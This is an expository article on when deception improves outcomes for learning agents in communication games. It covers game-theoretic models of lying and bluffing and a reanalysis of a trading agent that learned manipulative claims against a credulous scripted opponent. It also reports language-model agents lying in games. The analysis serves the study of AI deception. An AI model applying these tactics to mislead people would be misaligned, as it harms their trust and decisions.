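# When and how much deception improves outcomes for learning agents in games with communication

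## What counts as deception in a game, and how its benefit is measured

In a game with communication, players send each other messages as well as making moves, and a misleading message may serve a player better than an honest one. *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2014) gives an example from a game in which two players trade wheat, sheep and rock. Player A offers a sheep for a wheat. Player B needs wheat, but it refuses and says that it really needs rock. A now believes that B is short of rock, and offers a wheat in exchange for a rock. B accepts and gets the wheat it needed.

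Dialogue-systems researchers Efstathiou and Lemon trained a program to play this game. They rewarded it for good results, never for misleading anyone, and it learned to use statements like B's. Researchers can use experiments and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, to investigate whether such statements improve the results of a program that learns from play, by how much, and against which opponents. Both approaches need separate terms for several things that people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech.

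### Lying and deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) draws the most useful distinction, between lying and deception. In its basic model, a sender knows some fact about the world (the "state") and a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which both players understand as "the state is one of these". Such a message is true if the actual state is among those it names, and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if it names only the actual state. This test depends only on the message and the state, so a message can be a lie even if the receiver never listens to it.

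Deception does depend on the receiver. Sobel compares the beliefs that a message produces with the beliefs that some other available message would have produced, and calls the message deceptive if it leaves the receiver further from the truth. He makes "further" precise as follows. Write μ(m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m, and μ(n) for the beliefs after an alternative n that leaves the truth some chance. Then m is deceptive if

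μ(m) = p · μ(n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. In words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n, diluted with error.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose B needs wheat. If B said so, A would put 80% on wheat and 10% each on rock and sheep. After "I really need rock", A puts 80% on rock and 10% each on wheat and sheep. These mistaken beliefs equal one eighth of the beliefs that honesty would have produced plus seven eighths of a belief that puts 90% on rock, 10% on sheep and nothing on wheat, so the message is deceptive. It also follows that a sender cannot deceive a receiver whose beliefs stay the same whatever the sender says, even by lying.

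Lies that deceive nobody are common. Writers of recommendation letters overstate their candidates' abilities, but readers who expect this discount the praise and end up with an accurate view. On Sobel's account, the letters contain lies but do not deceive. Efstathiou and Lemon quote an example of the reverse, deception without a lie, from Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players trade resources. One player asks another for rock. The other has a rock but answers that he has lots of wheat. If he does have the wheat, his answer is a misleading truth, a true statement that falsely suggests he has no rock to trade.

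Not all philosophers separate lying from deception in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition on which a liar must intend the addressee to believe the false statement, but notes that other philosophers drop this requirement. One of their examples is a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of the defendant, without intending anyone to believe the testimony. Sobel's usage also drops the requirement. This is convenient for experiments because a researcher can check statements against facts without a theory of the speaker's intentions.

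Such a check only counts lies. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a sustainability game among agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The researchers compared each agent's stated intention for the next turn with what it then did, and found 44% of the statements dishonest even when the agents had no permission to lie. That figure does not show whether the other agents believed the statements or whether the speakers gained by them. Some of the mismatches may not have been lies, since an agent could have changed its plan.

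### Purpose and benefit

Studying what a player gains from deception requires a narrower definition than Sobel's. Here, deception is a message or action that a player chooses because it leads another player to a false belief that benefits the deceiver. A doctor who conceals a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient distress deceives under Sobel's definition but not under this one.

A definition of deception that depends on why a player sends a message is hard to apply to a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical view that deception requires intention, so misleading someone by accident does not count. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, considers only whether a system's signals produce false beliefs and whether the receiver's resulting actions benefit the system. A trained player allows a definition between these two. Training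 strengthens the moves that led to good results, so if a message led to good results by giving the opponent a false belief, the program sends it because of that effect, whether or not machines can have intentions.

With language models, researchers can also read what the model writes about its own choices. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used these reflections to distinguish deliberate deception from error, and reports that Google's Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns in the condition the paper labels neutral. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the model planned to deceive, because a model's written account of a choice may not match the process that produced it.

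A bluff is a message or bet that represents a player's position as stronger than it is. The usual example is a large bet on a poor hand in poker, and as Sobel points out it need not involve a lie, because natural language does not fix what a bet means. (His own technical use of "bluff" is wider, and includes playing a strong hand as though it were weak.)

Withholding information is harder to classify. A card player who hides her hand keeps her opponents ignorant without necessarily giving them a false belief. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion, which seems the right standard for games. Sobel's formal test is broader and counts telling part of the truth as deceptive if the sender could have disclosed all of it. By that standard, much ordinary secrecy would be deception.

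In social deduction games such as Werewolf or Among Us, some players hide their role and the others try to find them out by talking. A hidden player's false claim of innocence is deception even though the rules invite it, because it aims to change votes. The rules are relevant only to whether the deception is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* lists role play among the ways to say something false without lying, but hidden players differ from actors, whose lines do not aim to convince the audience of anything. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of Among Us, likewise treats deception as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes.

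Most of the messages in these games are cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. "I really need rock" is cheap talk, but a poker bet is not, because it puts money at risk. Cheap talk can still matter a great deal. According to *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), it does not directly affect payoffs (what each outcome is worth to each player), but people's responses to it do.

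### Players that learn and players that do not

A learning agent is a player whose strategy changes with the results of earlier games. In some experiments, the strategy consists of stored numbers that a training procedure adjusts. In others, a language model stays fixed, but the written instructions it reads before playing change from game to game.

The reward is the score that training tries to raise. Efstathiou and Lemon gave their agent 1,000 for a win, 500 for a draw and −100 for a loss, with no adjustment for how it won. If false statements become frequent under such a scheme, they probably helped raise the score, though a useless statement can also survive training if it doesn't lower the score.

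A rule-based opponent follows fixed, hand-written rules and does not learn, but it can still hold false beliefs in a behavioural sense. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a test from Ward and colleagues in which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. A researcher can apply the test by changing the input and watching the behaviour. When one script in the trading game receives "I really need rock", it becomes less likely to hand over rock and more likely to hand over wheat or sheep, so the sentence can deceive it in this sense. Another script ignores the sentence and so cannot be deceived by it.

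A credulous opponent acts on what others say as if it were true. Sobel shows that if the receiver is fully credulous, every lie leads it to assign zero probability to the truth. The number of lies an agent tells such an opponent is therefore a fair guide to how often it creates false beliefs, although the count omits true statements that mislead. The count can be a very poor guide when the opponent is adaptive, meaning that it changes its response after a deception.

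In game theory, a best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Sally's payoff is 2 if she has high ability and gets the demanding job, 1 if she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, and 0 if the job doesn't match her ability. The employer also prefers a match. Honesty and trust form an equilibrium because the employer's best response to an honest report is to believe it, and Sally's best response to an employer who believes her is to be honest, since a lie would get her 0.

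If the demanding job is instead worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, a low-ability Sally who faces a trusting employer can raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by lying. Honesty with trust is then no longer an equilibrium, although the employer would still do well if Sally stayed honest.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The deception gain is the change in an agent's result when deceptive moves become available and all else stays the same. Two possible measures of the result are the win rate, which is the share of games the agent wins, and the margin, which is the agent's win rate minus its opponent's, in percentage points.

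| | Without deceptive moves | With deceptive moves | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wins | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| Opponent wins | 46% | 42% | −4 points |
| Draws | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| Margin | 4 points | 14 points | +10 points |

If an agent's win rate rises from 50% to 56% and its draw rate falls by 2 points, researchers can correctly report a gain of 6 points in win rate or 10 points in margin, which is the win rate minus the loss rate. The margin changes more because turning a loss into a win both adds a win and removes a loss. In general, the change in margin equals twice the change in win rate plus the change in draw rate (here 2 × 6 − 2 = 10). Researchers could also report that the agent wins 12% more games, since 56 is 12% more than 50.

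In the abstract of *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, a short paper on the same trading game, Efstathiou and Lemon write that their agent wins "10.5% more games", but 10.5 points is the change in margin. The win rate rose by about 6.4 points.

The precision of the measured benefit also depends on the number of games. With 100 games in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two win rates near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so a true gain of 6 points could easily go undetected. With 10,000 games in each condition, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

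The correlation between how often an agent lies and how often it wins is not the same as the benefit of lying, and can have the opposite sign. Suppose an agent plays 200 games and starts half of them ahead and half behind. Lying raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points in either position, from 80% to 90% when ahead and from 30% to 40% when behind. The agent lies in 80 of the games it starts behind but in only 20 of those it starts ahead. On average, it then wins 50 of the 100 games in which it lies and 70 of the 100 in which it does not, so lying is correlated with losing even though it improves the agent's chances in both positions.

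The correlation between lying and winning can just as easily overstate the benefit of deception. A more capable model may lie more often than a weaker one and also play better in every other respect, so wins that came from general skill would look like a result of lying. In a social deduction game, a player who survives longer has more turns in which to lie. Hidden players have to mislead the others whatever their chances of winning, so comparing them with everyone else partly measures which side the rules favour.

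Only a fair comparison between agents with and without the deceptive option rules out these explanations. If a researcher takes an agent that trained with lies and blocks them, the agent is left with only part of its strategy, and its poor results will exaggerate the benefit of deception. The proper baseline, which Efstathiou and Lemon used, is an agent that trained without the option and had the chance to become good at honest play. New messages can also have honest uses. If an agent that could not talk at all receives a set of sentences that it may use truly or falsely, some of the improvement may come from talking rather than deceiving. A stricter design would give both agents the same sentences and require one of them to be truthful.

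The gain from deception also depends on both the agent and its opponent. Being able to deceive cannot hurt a fully trained agent against a fixed opponent, even one that punishes deception, because the agent can choose not to deceive. It can hurt against an adaptive opponent, which may stop believing even the agent's honest messages if it knows the agent is able to lie.

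## What game theory says about when deception pays

How much a player can gain by deceiving another depends on how much their interests conflict. When two players want the same outcome, as Sally and her employer did in the first version of the job example, neither gains from being able to lie.

Talk can fail even between players like these. Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what she knows and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing alone, since the messages carry no information and the receiver would ignore them even if they did. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The outcome is more plausible for programs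 that begin training with no shared language.

### Pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. In the lecture *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) argues that in any equilibrium of such a game, cheap talk carries no information and the receiver ignores it. If the sender's messages did carry information about her plans, the receiver would use it to raise his own payoff, which would lower hers, so she would do better to make her messages uninformative.

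This argument applies once both players have adjusted to each other. A guessing game shows what can happen before that. A sender hides a coin in one of two boxes and names a box. The hearer opens one box and wins if the coin is inside; otherwise the sender wins. Suppose a share c of hearers believe the sender and the rest guess at random. A sender who lies beats all of the believers and half of the others, so her chance of winning is

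c + (1 − c)/2 = 1/2 + c/2.

A silent sender wins half the time. Lying raises her chance of winning by c/2, where c is the fraction of hearers who believe her. If 40% believe her, she wins 70% of games, 20 percentage points more than with silence. If she had to name the right box, she would win only 30%, so lying gains twice as much against that baseline.

Now suppose that a share i of hearers have learned to invert the message and open the box the sender did not name. A lie then wins with probability 1/2 + (c − i)/2. Lying gives the sender no advantage when inverters are as common as believers, and it lowers her chance of winning when they are more common.

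At that point the sender can win by telling the truth. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lies in ambush along one of two roads and lights campfires there. The fires truthfully show where he is, but his enemy Cao Cao takes them for a trick, chooses that road and walks into the ambush. The only policy that no hearer can exploit is to lie exactly half the time, and those lies deceive no hearer who knows the policy.

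How long the gain from lying lasts depends on how quickly hearers adapt. If a hearer believes every message for 10 rounds and then guesses at random, a sender who always lies wins 75% of the rounds in a 20-round match but only 50.5% in a 1,000-round match. If the hearer instead starts assuming the opposite of each message after round 10 and the sender keeps lying, the sender wins half the rounds in the short match and 1% in the long one.

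A sender can also wait before she lies. Crawford summarises a 1985 model by Sobel in which the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy tells the truth until she gets a sufficiently important opportunity to lie, then lies and uses up the trust she has built. Such a player could appear honest in an experiment with short matches or uniformly low stakes.

### Partly shared interests

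Many conversations fall between these extremes. In the version of the job example where the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, she and the employer both want her in that job if her ability is high. But cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium, because Sally would also claim high ability if hers were low. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, the employer gets 1 from a high-ability worker in the demanding job, 3 from a low-ability worker in the undemanding job and 0 from a mismatch. If the employer thinks the two abilities are equally likely and learns nothing more, it always offers the undemanding job.

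Sally then gets 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low, an average of 0.5. If she could not lie and the employer knew it, she would average 1.5. With a credulous employer, she could get 2 by always claiming high ability. Being able to lie therefore raises her average payoff by 0.5 if the employer is credulous and lowers it by 1 if the employer is rational.

The standard model of partial conflict comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The sender knows a number t, and the receiver chooses an action a after hearing her message. They proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible values of t into intervals and reports only which interval t lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired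 it. The theorem stands.)

In a common example, t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants a to equal t and loses (a − t)². The sender wants a to be higher by a fixed amount b, say 0.1, and loses (a − t − b)². Exact messages cannot work. If the receiver took the sender's number literally, the sender would add 0.1 to it. If the receiver then subtracted 0.1, the sender would add 0.2, and so on.

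Vague messages can still convey some information. Suppose the sender says "low" if t is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The receiver's best responses are the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender with t = 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is exactly halfway between them, so she is indifferent between the messages. Senders below 0.3 prefer the result of "low", and senders above it prefer the result of "high". A sender below 0.3 would still like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would raise the action too much. In general, the dividing point is 1/2 − 2b, so once b reaches 1/4 the "low" interval disappears and only babbling remains.

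| Situation (b = 0.1) | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|
| The sender can only report t exactly, and the receiver knows it | 0.010 |
| The sender lies to a credulous receiver | almost 0 |
| "Low" and "high" messages, rational receiver | 0.041 |
| Babbling | 0.093 |

As in Sally's case, the sender gains a little from being able to lie if the receiver is credulous and loses more if he is rational. A sender who expects to meet rational receivers should therefore want a way to make herself unable to lie.

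### Credulous and sophisticated players

People don't behave exactly as these equilibria predict. Crawford's lecture describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which the sender saw a number from 1 to 5, sent a number from 1 to 5, and wanted the receiver's action to exceed the true number by 0, 1 or 2. When the difference was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was 2, babbling was the only equilibrium, and the receiver should always have chosen 3. Senders instead exaggerated upwards, but still sent higher numbers when the true number was higher. Their messages therefore gave receivers some information, but receivers trusted them too much and chose actions above their best response.

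Crawford explains these results with "level-k" thinking, in which players start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a few steps beyond it. The simplest receiver believes the message. A sender who expects this adds b to the true number. A receiver who expects that sender subtracts b, and a sender who expects that receiver adds 2b. A receiver who subtracts too little ends up with a false belief that suits the sender. The theory describes how people respond to a game they haven't played before, and Crawford accepts that players can learn an equilibrium if they repeat the game often enough.

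*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) mixes such players with fully rational ones to explain when lying works, using the D-Day landings as an example. The Allies choose whether to attack Calais or Normandy, and the Germans choose which to defend. Before the attack, the Allies send a message about where they will land, and sending it does not directly affect either side's payoffs. The historical message was a fake army in the Thames Estuary, which pointed to Calais. The Allies' payoffs are as follows, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

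| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Here a is greater than 1 because a surprise attack is easier at Calais. If everyone is rational and knows that the others are too, the message is useless and both sides randomise. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a) and earn a/(1 + a) on average, or 0.58 if a is 1.4.

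Crawford then fills each role at random from a population that includes simple types, whom he calls "Mortal". Among Mortal senders, Truth-tellers announce Calais and attack it, while Liars announce Normandy and attack Calais. Among Mortal receivers, Believers defend the place named in the message and Inverters defend the other one. Sophisticated players know how common each type is, but not which type they face, and choose their best response.

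If Believers outnumber Inverters, a sophisticated sender should lie, and she has two lies to choose from. If she announces Normandy and attacks Calais, she wins *a* against each Believer but nothing against sophisticated receivers, who defend Calais because they know that Liars attack there. If she announces Calais and attacks Normandy, she wins only 1 against each Believer, but may also win 1 against each sophisticated receiver. Let *B*, *I* and *S* be the shares of Believers, Inverters and sophisticated receivers. Attacking Normandy is better when *B* + *S* > *aB*, or equivalently *aB* + *I* < 1.

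A sophisticated receiver defends Calais even though he expects a sophisticated sender to attack Normandy, because he cannot tell her apart from a Truth-teller, who sends the same message and really will attack Calais. He loses a each time he leaves Calais open to a Truth-teller, and 1 each time he leaves Normandy open to a sophisticated sender. Defending Calais therefore loses him less on average as long as the share of sophisticated senders is less than a times the share of Truth-tellers. He loses to the sophisticated sender without holding any false belief about how likely each attack is.

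To see the size of the effect, suppose a is 1.4 and 20% of senders are sophisticated, 20% are Truth-tellers and 60% are Liars. Among receivers, 40% are sophisticated, 45% are Believers and 15% are Inverters. These invented shares satisfy both conditions, and Crawford's formulas give the following average results.

| Sender | Payoff | Receiver | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.85 | Sophisticated | −0.20 |
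| Liar | 0.63 | Inverter | −0.28 |
| Truth-teller | 0.21 | Believer | −1.04 |

The sophisticated sender gets 0.85, compared with the 0.58 she would get if everyone were rational. Only 0.45 of her 0.85 comes from Believers. The other 0.40 comes from sophisticated receivers who are guarding against other senders. Believers do far worse than the −0.58 a receiver would get if everyone were rational.

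Crawford thinks the conditions for this outcome are realistic. If a is 1.4, Believers are three times as common as Inverters, and Liars are three times as common as Truth-tellers, the outcome requires fewer than 58% of receivers to be Believers and fewer than 26% of senders to be sophisticated. With more Believers, the sophisticated sender switches to announcing Normandy and attacking Calais. The model therefore offers an explanation of why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the more valuable target. There may have been too few Believers to make it worthwhile.

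When sophisticated players are common in both roles, they randomise in a way that offsets the predictable behaviour of the simple types. Suppose 80% of players in each role are sophisticated. Liars still announce Normandy and attack Calais, but enough sophisticated senders announce Normandy and attack it that the message no longer reveals anything about the target. A Believer who trusts it loses 0.58 on average, the same as a sophisticated receiver. Sophisticated receivers similarly remove any advantage a Liar could get from Believers. The abstract of the paper's published version, *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), describes these strategies as protecting all players from exploitation.

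This protection requires many sophisticated players. For the balance to hold, only 1/(1 + a) of attacks can go to Calais, which is 42% when a is 1.4. Every simple sender attacks Calais, so at least 58% of senders must be sophisticated. Likewise, Believers can make up at most 42% of receivers, because they all defend Normandy when they hear "Normandy". If sophisticated senders are common but sophisticated receivers are rare, there are intermediate equilibria in which sophisticated senders randomise only their messages and keep a smaller advantage over the simple types.

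Sophisticated players never do worse than simple ones in this model and often do better. Crawford suggests that if successful types become more common over time, the sophisticated share will grow until it reaches or comes close to the range where all types earn the same. This growth may stop sooner if thinking harder takes effort. In such a population, lying would be profitable mainly before the other players catch up.

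### When lying is costly

In the models so far, lying does not directly lower the sender's payoff. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. He gives several reasons for it: an auditor may detect and punish the lie, falsifying a report takes effort, and experiments suggest that people dislike lying. There is no reason to expect a program trained only to win to dislike lying, but the other reasons can apply to it.

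In Kartik's equilibria, almost every sender exaggerates, even though lying directly lowers her payoff. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so he is not systematically deceived. The sender still exaggerates because the receiver would discount an honest message too and conclude that t was lower than it is.

The size of a sender's lies is a poor guide to whether they succeed. In an example where b is still 0.1, the sender's penalty for lying is 0.5 times the square of her exaggeration, and she can claim t is as high as she likes. In an equilibrium where the receiver subtracts a fixed amount from her claim, she exaggerates by 0.2, he subtracts 0.2, and he learns t exactly. Her total loss is 0.03, of which 0.02 is the penalty for lying. If she could only tell the truth, and he knew this, she would lose just 0.01. She would fool a credulous receiver but exaggerate to him by only about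 0.07, a third as much, because exaggerating more would increase her penalty by more than it reduced her loss from his action.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved that this kind of full revelation is possible with arbitrarily small lying costs when t has no upper limit. Kartik later showed that a limit prevents it. Senders with high values of t run out of room to exaggerate, so several make the same highest claims and the receiver cannot tell them apart. More senders bunch at the top as lying costs fall, and messages approach the truth as those costs become very large.

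Credulous receivers can have a similar effect to a lying cost. Kartik points to work by Ottaviani and Squintani in which the receiver may be naive. This gives the sender a reason to limit her exaggeration, because a naive receiver might believe an extreme claim and choose an action even higher than the sender wants. A rational receiver can then learn from her claims.

### Bluffing with a bet

Poker bets are also costly messages, but their cost depends on how the opponent responds. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* traces the mathematical study of two-player poker to a 1938 book by Borel and a 1944 book by von Neumann and Morgenstern. A much simpler game than theirs can show why bluffing pays.

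The pot contains 1. One player, the bettor, holds a hand that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she knows which. She can bet 1 or check, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1. When she bets with the winning hand, she gains 1 if he folds and 2 if he calls. When she bets with the losing hand, she gains 1 if he folds and loses 1 if he calls.

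If she never bluffs, an opponent who knows this folds whenever she bets. She wins the pot half the time and averages 0.5, the same as if there were no betting. If she instead always bets the winning hand and bets the losing one half the time, one bet in three is a bluff. Calling risks 1 to win 2, so the opponent breaks even by calling and cannot reduce her average below 0.75. Bluffing more often does not help, since an opponent who knows that she bets every hand will always call.

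| Bettor's average | Opponent always folds | Opponent calls half the time | Opponent always calls | Opponent best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bluffs with half of losing hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium opponent calls half the time, so a bluff wins 1 and loses 1 equally often and earns nothing on average. Bluffing helps the bettor when she holds the winning hand, which now earns an average of 1.5 because he sometimes calls. A researcher who examined only her bluffs would wrongly conclude that bluffing was useless.

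Bluffing would also show no benefit against a fixed opponent who calls half the time, since all three bettors earn 0.75 against him. Against an opponent who adapts, a bettor who bluffs with half of her losing hands makes a lasting gain of 0.25, because he would stop calling if she stopped bluffing. In the guessing game, by contrast, the gain disappears when the hearer adapts.

Bets differ from cheap talk in this way because they change the payoffs. If the bettor could only announce that she had the winning hand, she would do so with either hand and her opponent would ignore it. When she has to bet, a call earns her an extra 1 with the winning hand and costs her 1 with the losing one, so she bets the winning hand more often. In equilibrium, a bet raises the probability her opponent assigns to her having the winning hand from 1/2 to 2/3. When she is bluffing, this leaves his belief further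 from the truth than a check would have. The bluff therefore deceives him by Sobel's test, even though he knows exactly how often she bluffs.

### Predictions for experiments

For cheap talk, these models predict that deception brings a lasting gain only if the players' interests conflict to some degree, some hearers are credulous, and hearers adapt slowly. Researchers can vary each condition separately.

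Deception should gain the sender nothing if both players have the same payoffs. In the example with intervals, lying to a credulous receiver gains the sender about b², so doubling the conflict b should roughly quadruple the gain. As b grows, a receiver who learns should trust the sender's messages less, and not at all once b reaches 1/4.

Researchers can test the effect of credulity most easily with a scripted receiver, because they can set how often it believes a message. In the guessing game, a lying sender should win 10 percentage points more than a silent one against a receiver that believes 20% of messages, and 20 points more against one that believes 40%. A smaller gain would suggest that the sender had not learned to lie often enough.

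A researcher can measure adaptation by training two copies of the same hearer, stopping one from learning, and letting the sender play both. The sender's gain from lying in the guessing game should persist against the frozen copy and shrink against the one that keeps learning. Bluffs with real stakes need a separate test, since a player can profit from them even against an opponent who is neither gullible nor slow to learn.

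## A trading game against a scripted opponent

Efstathiou and Lemon built their wheat, sheep and rock game, Taikun, to test whether an agent that can mislead its trading partner wins more often than one that cannot. Two of their 2014 papers on it appear to contain the first controlled measurement of this. Rieser, Lemon and Keizer (2012) had already announced a plan, in *Opponent Modelling for Optimising Strategic Dialogue*, to learn negotiation strategies, including deception and hiding information, from records of people playing Settlers of Catan. Efstathiou and Lemon started instead with a small invented game that a computer could play millions of times.

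### How the game works

The learning agent wins by collecting four wheat and five rock, and its opponent wins by collecting four wheat and five sheep, so wheat is the only resource they both need. Neither player sees what the other holds.

Each player starts with one of each resource. A round then has three steps:

1. The game changes one of each player's resources at random, by adding two or removing one. It leaves alone any resource of which the player already has five or more.
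2. The agent may offer to swap one unit of a resource for one unit of another, and the opponent answers "OK" or "No".
3. The opponent may make an offer of the same kind, and the agent answers.

The random changes add more than they remove, so someone eventually wins even if nobody trades. Good trades bring a win sooner. If both players reach their goals in the same round, the game is a draw.

The opponent follows a hand-written script: it never asks for rock, offers rock whenever it has some, and gives up wheat or sheep only when it has more than it needs. This strategy is fairly strong. An agent that moves at random wins 32% of games against it and loses 66%, and a learning agent needs about 100,000 practice games before it wins more often than it loses.

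In the first experiment, the agent has seven actions on its turn: six swaps and doing nothing. The second experiment adds three claims, "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" and "I really need sheep". These claims are fixed items on the agent's list of actions, and it learns only what tends to happen after it picks one.

The learning method is SARSA, which is short for state, action, reward, state, action. A state here consists of the agent's own resources and whose turn it is. The program counts each resource from 0 to 19, so there are 20 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 16,000 states. For every state s and action a, the agent stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates how well games turn out after it takes that action in that state. When it reaches a new state s′ and chooses its next action a′, it revises the earlier estimate:

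Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, α controls how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ, which was 0.9, makes later results count for slightly less. Suppose the estimate for saying "I really need rock" in some state is 500, and the next state and action have an estimate of 700. If there is no immediate reward and α is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 513. A claim that brings no immediate reward can therefore gain value from the trades that follow it. The longer of the two papers uses SARSA(λ), which also applies part of each correction to earlier moves in the same game.

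At the start of training, the agent picks a random action 20% of the time to explore, and this share falls to zero by the end. In the first two experiments of the longer paper, the agent trained for 1.5 million games against each opponent and then played 20,000 test games.

### The size of the gain

In the first experiment, the opponent ignores talk. In the second, the agent can make claims and the opponent believes them. The experiments are still comparable despite these two changes, because the second opponent follows the same script as the first until it receives a claim, so the two should play alike against a silent agent.

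| | Agent wins | Opponent wins | Draws | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer paper, no claims | 49.5% | 45.555% | 4.945% | 3.945 |
| Longer paper, claims | 59.17% | 39.755% | 1.075% | 19.415 |
| Change | +9.67 | −5.8 | −3.87 | +15.47 |
| Short paper, no claims | 49.23% | 45.62% | 5.15% | 3.61 |
| Short paper, claims | 55.585% | 41.44% | 2.975% | 14.145 |
| Change | +6.355 | −4.18 | −2.175 | +10.535 |

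In the abstract of the longer paper, Efstathiou and Lemon write that the agent learns to win "an additional 15.47% of games". Like the short paper's 10.5%, that figure is the change in margin, 19.415 minus 3.945. The win rate rose by 9.67 points. In 20,000 test games per condition, the agent won 11,834 with claims and 9,900 without them. That is 1,934 more wins, whereas an additional 15.47% of games would have been 3,094.

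Efstathiou and Lemon trained the agent differently for the short paper. They used a simpler form of SARSA for 5.5 million games and rewarded a draw as much as a win.

With 20,000 test games in each condition, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about 0.5 percentage points, so luck in the test games cannot explain either gain. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because each result comes from one trained agent. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations*, Efstathiou (2016) reports repeating a training run in an earlier version of the game. Both runs produced agents that won far more often than their opponent, but one agent relied mainly on "I need rock" and the other on "I need sheep".

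### What the agent said

Efstathiou and Lemon counted the actions of both agents over the 20,000 test games in the longer paper.

| Action | Without claims | With claims |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 81,969 | 144,727 |
| Offer rock for wheat or sheep | 159,120 | 118,501 |
| Offer wheat for rock | 8,077 | 46,028 |
| Offer wheat for sheep | 0 | 10,358 |
| Offer sheep for wheat | 6,429 | 24,687 |
| Offer sheep for rock | 23,888 | 31,132 |
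| "I really need wheat" | – | 68,974 |
| "I really need rock" | – | 87,123 |
| "I really need sheep" | – | 18 |

The agent made nearly eight claims per game and almost never lied. It needs wheat and rock to win, so its claims to need them were true, except perhaps when it already had enough of the resource it named. It lied outright, by claiming to need sheep, only 18 times in 20,000 games.

Efstathiou and Lemon regard the true claims as manipulative because of what they leave out. Both players know that winning takes more than one resource, so "I really need rock" suggests that the speaker does not need the other two. The credulous opponent is scripted to respond as if this were so. According to Efstathiou, it starts each game equally willing to give each resource, with a weight of 33.3% on each. Every claim lowers the weight of the named resource by 5 percentage points and raises each of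 the others by 2.5. Even when "I really need rock" is true, it therefore makes the opponent more willing to give wheat, which the agent also needs.

However, two such claims partly correct each other. The agent averaged about 4.4 claims per game about rock and 3.4 about wheat. Applying the script's steps to those averages gives weights of roughly 20% on rock, 27% on wheat and 53% on sheep. So by the end of an average game, the opponent acts as if the agent has little use for sheep, which is true.

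Efstathiou and Lemon explain that the agent profits by using its claims to collect sheep, which only the opponent needs, and then offering some back in exchange for rock. The averages may include games in which the agent kept to a single claim and did create a false impression. Still, much of the 9.67 points probably came from the opponent's poor responses to accurate information rather than from false beliefs about the agent's needs.

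The other counts fit this account. Without claims, 86% of the agent's actions were doing nothing or offering rock, which the opponent never accepts. The agent made about two serious offers per game and turned down 94 of the opponent's offers for every one it accepted. With claims, it made five to six serious offers per game and turned down 2.5 of the opponent's offers for every one it accepted. It also took about 27 actions per game instead of 14. If each action uses up a turn, games lasted almost twice as long, as expected if the opponent kept giving away the sheep it needed to finish.

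All but 18 of the 156,115 claims in the table were true, so an agent limited to true statements could have made nearly all of them and would presumably have won about as often. In this run, the agent benefited from being able to talk to an opponent whose reactions it could exploit, and being able to lie added almost nothing.

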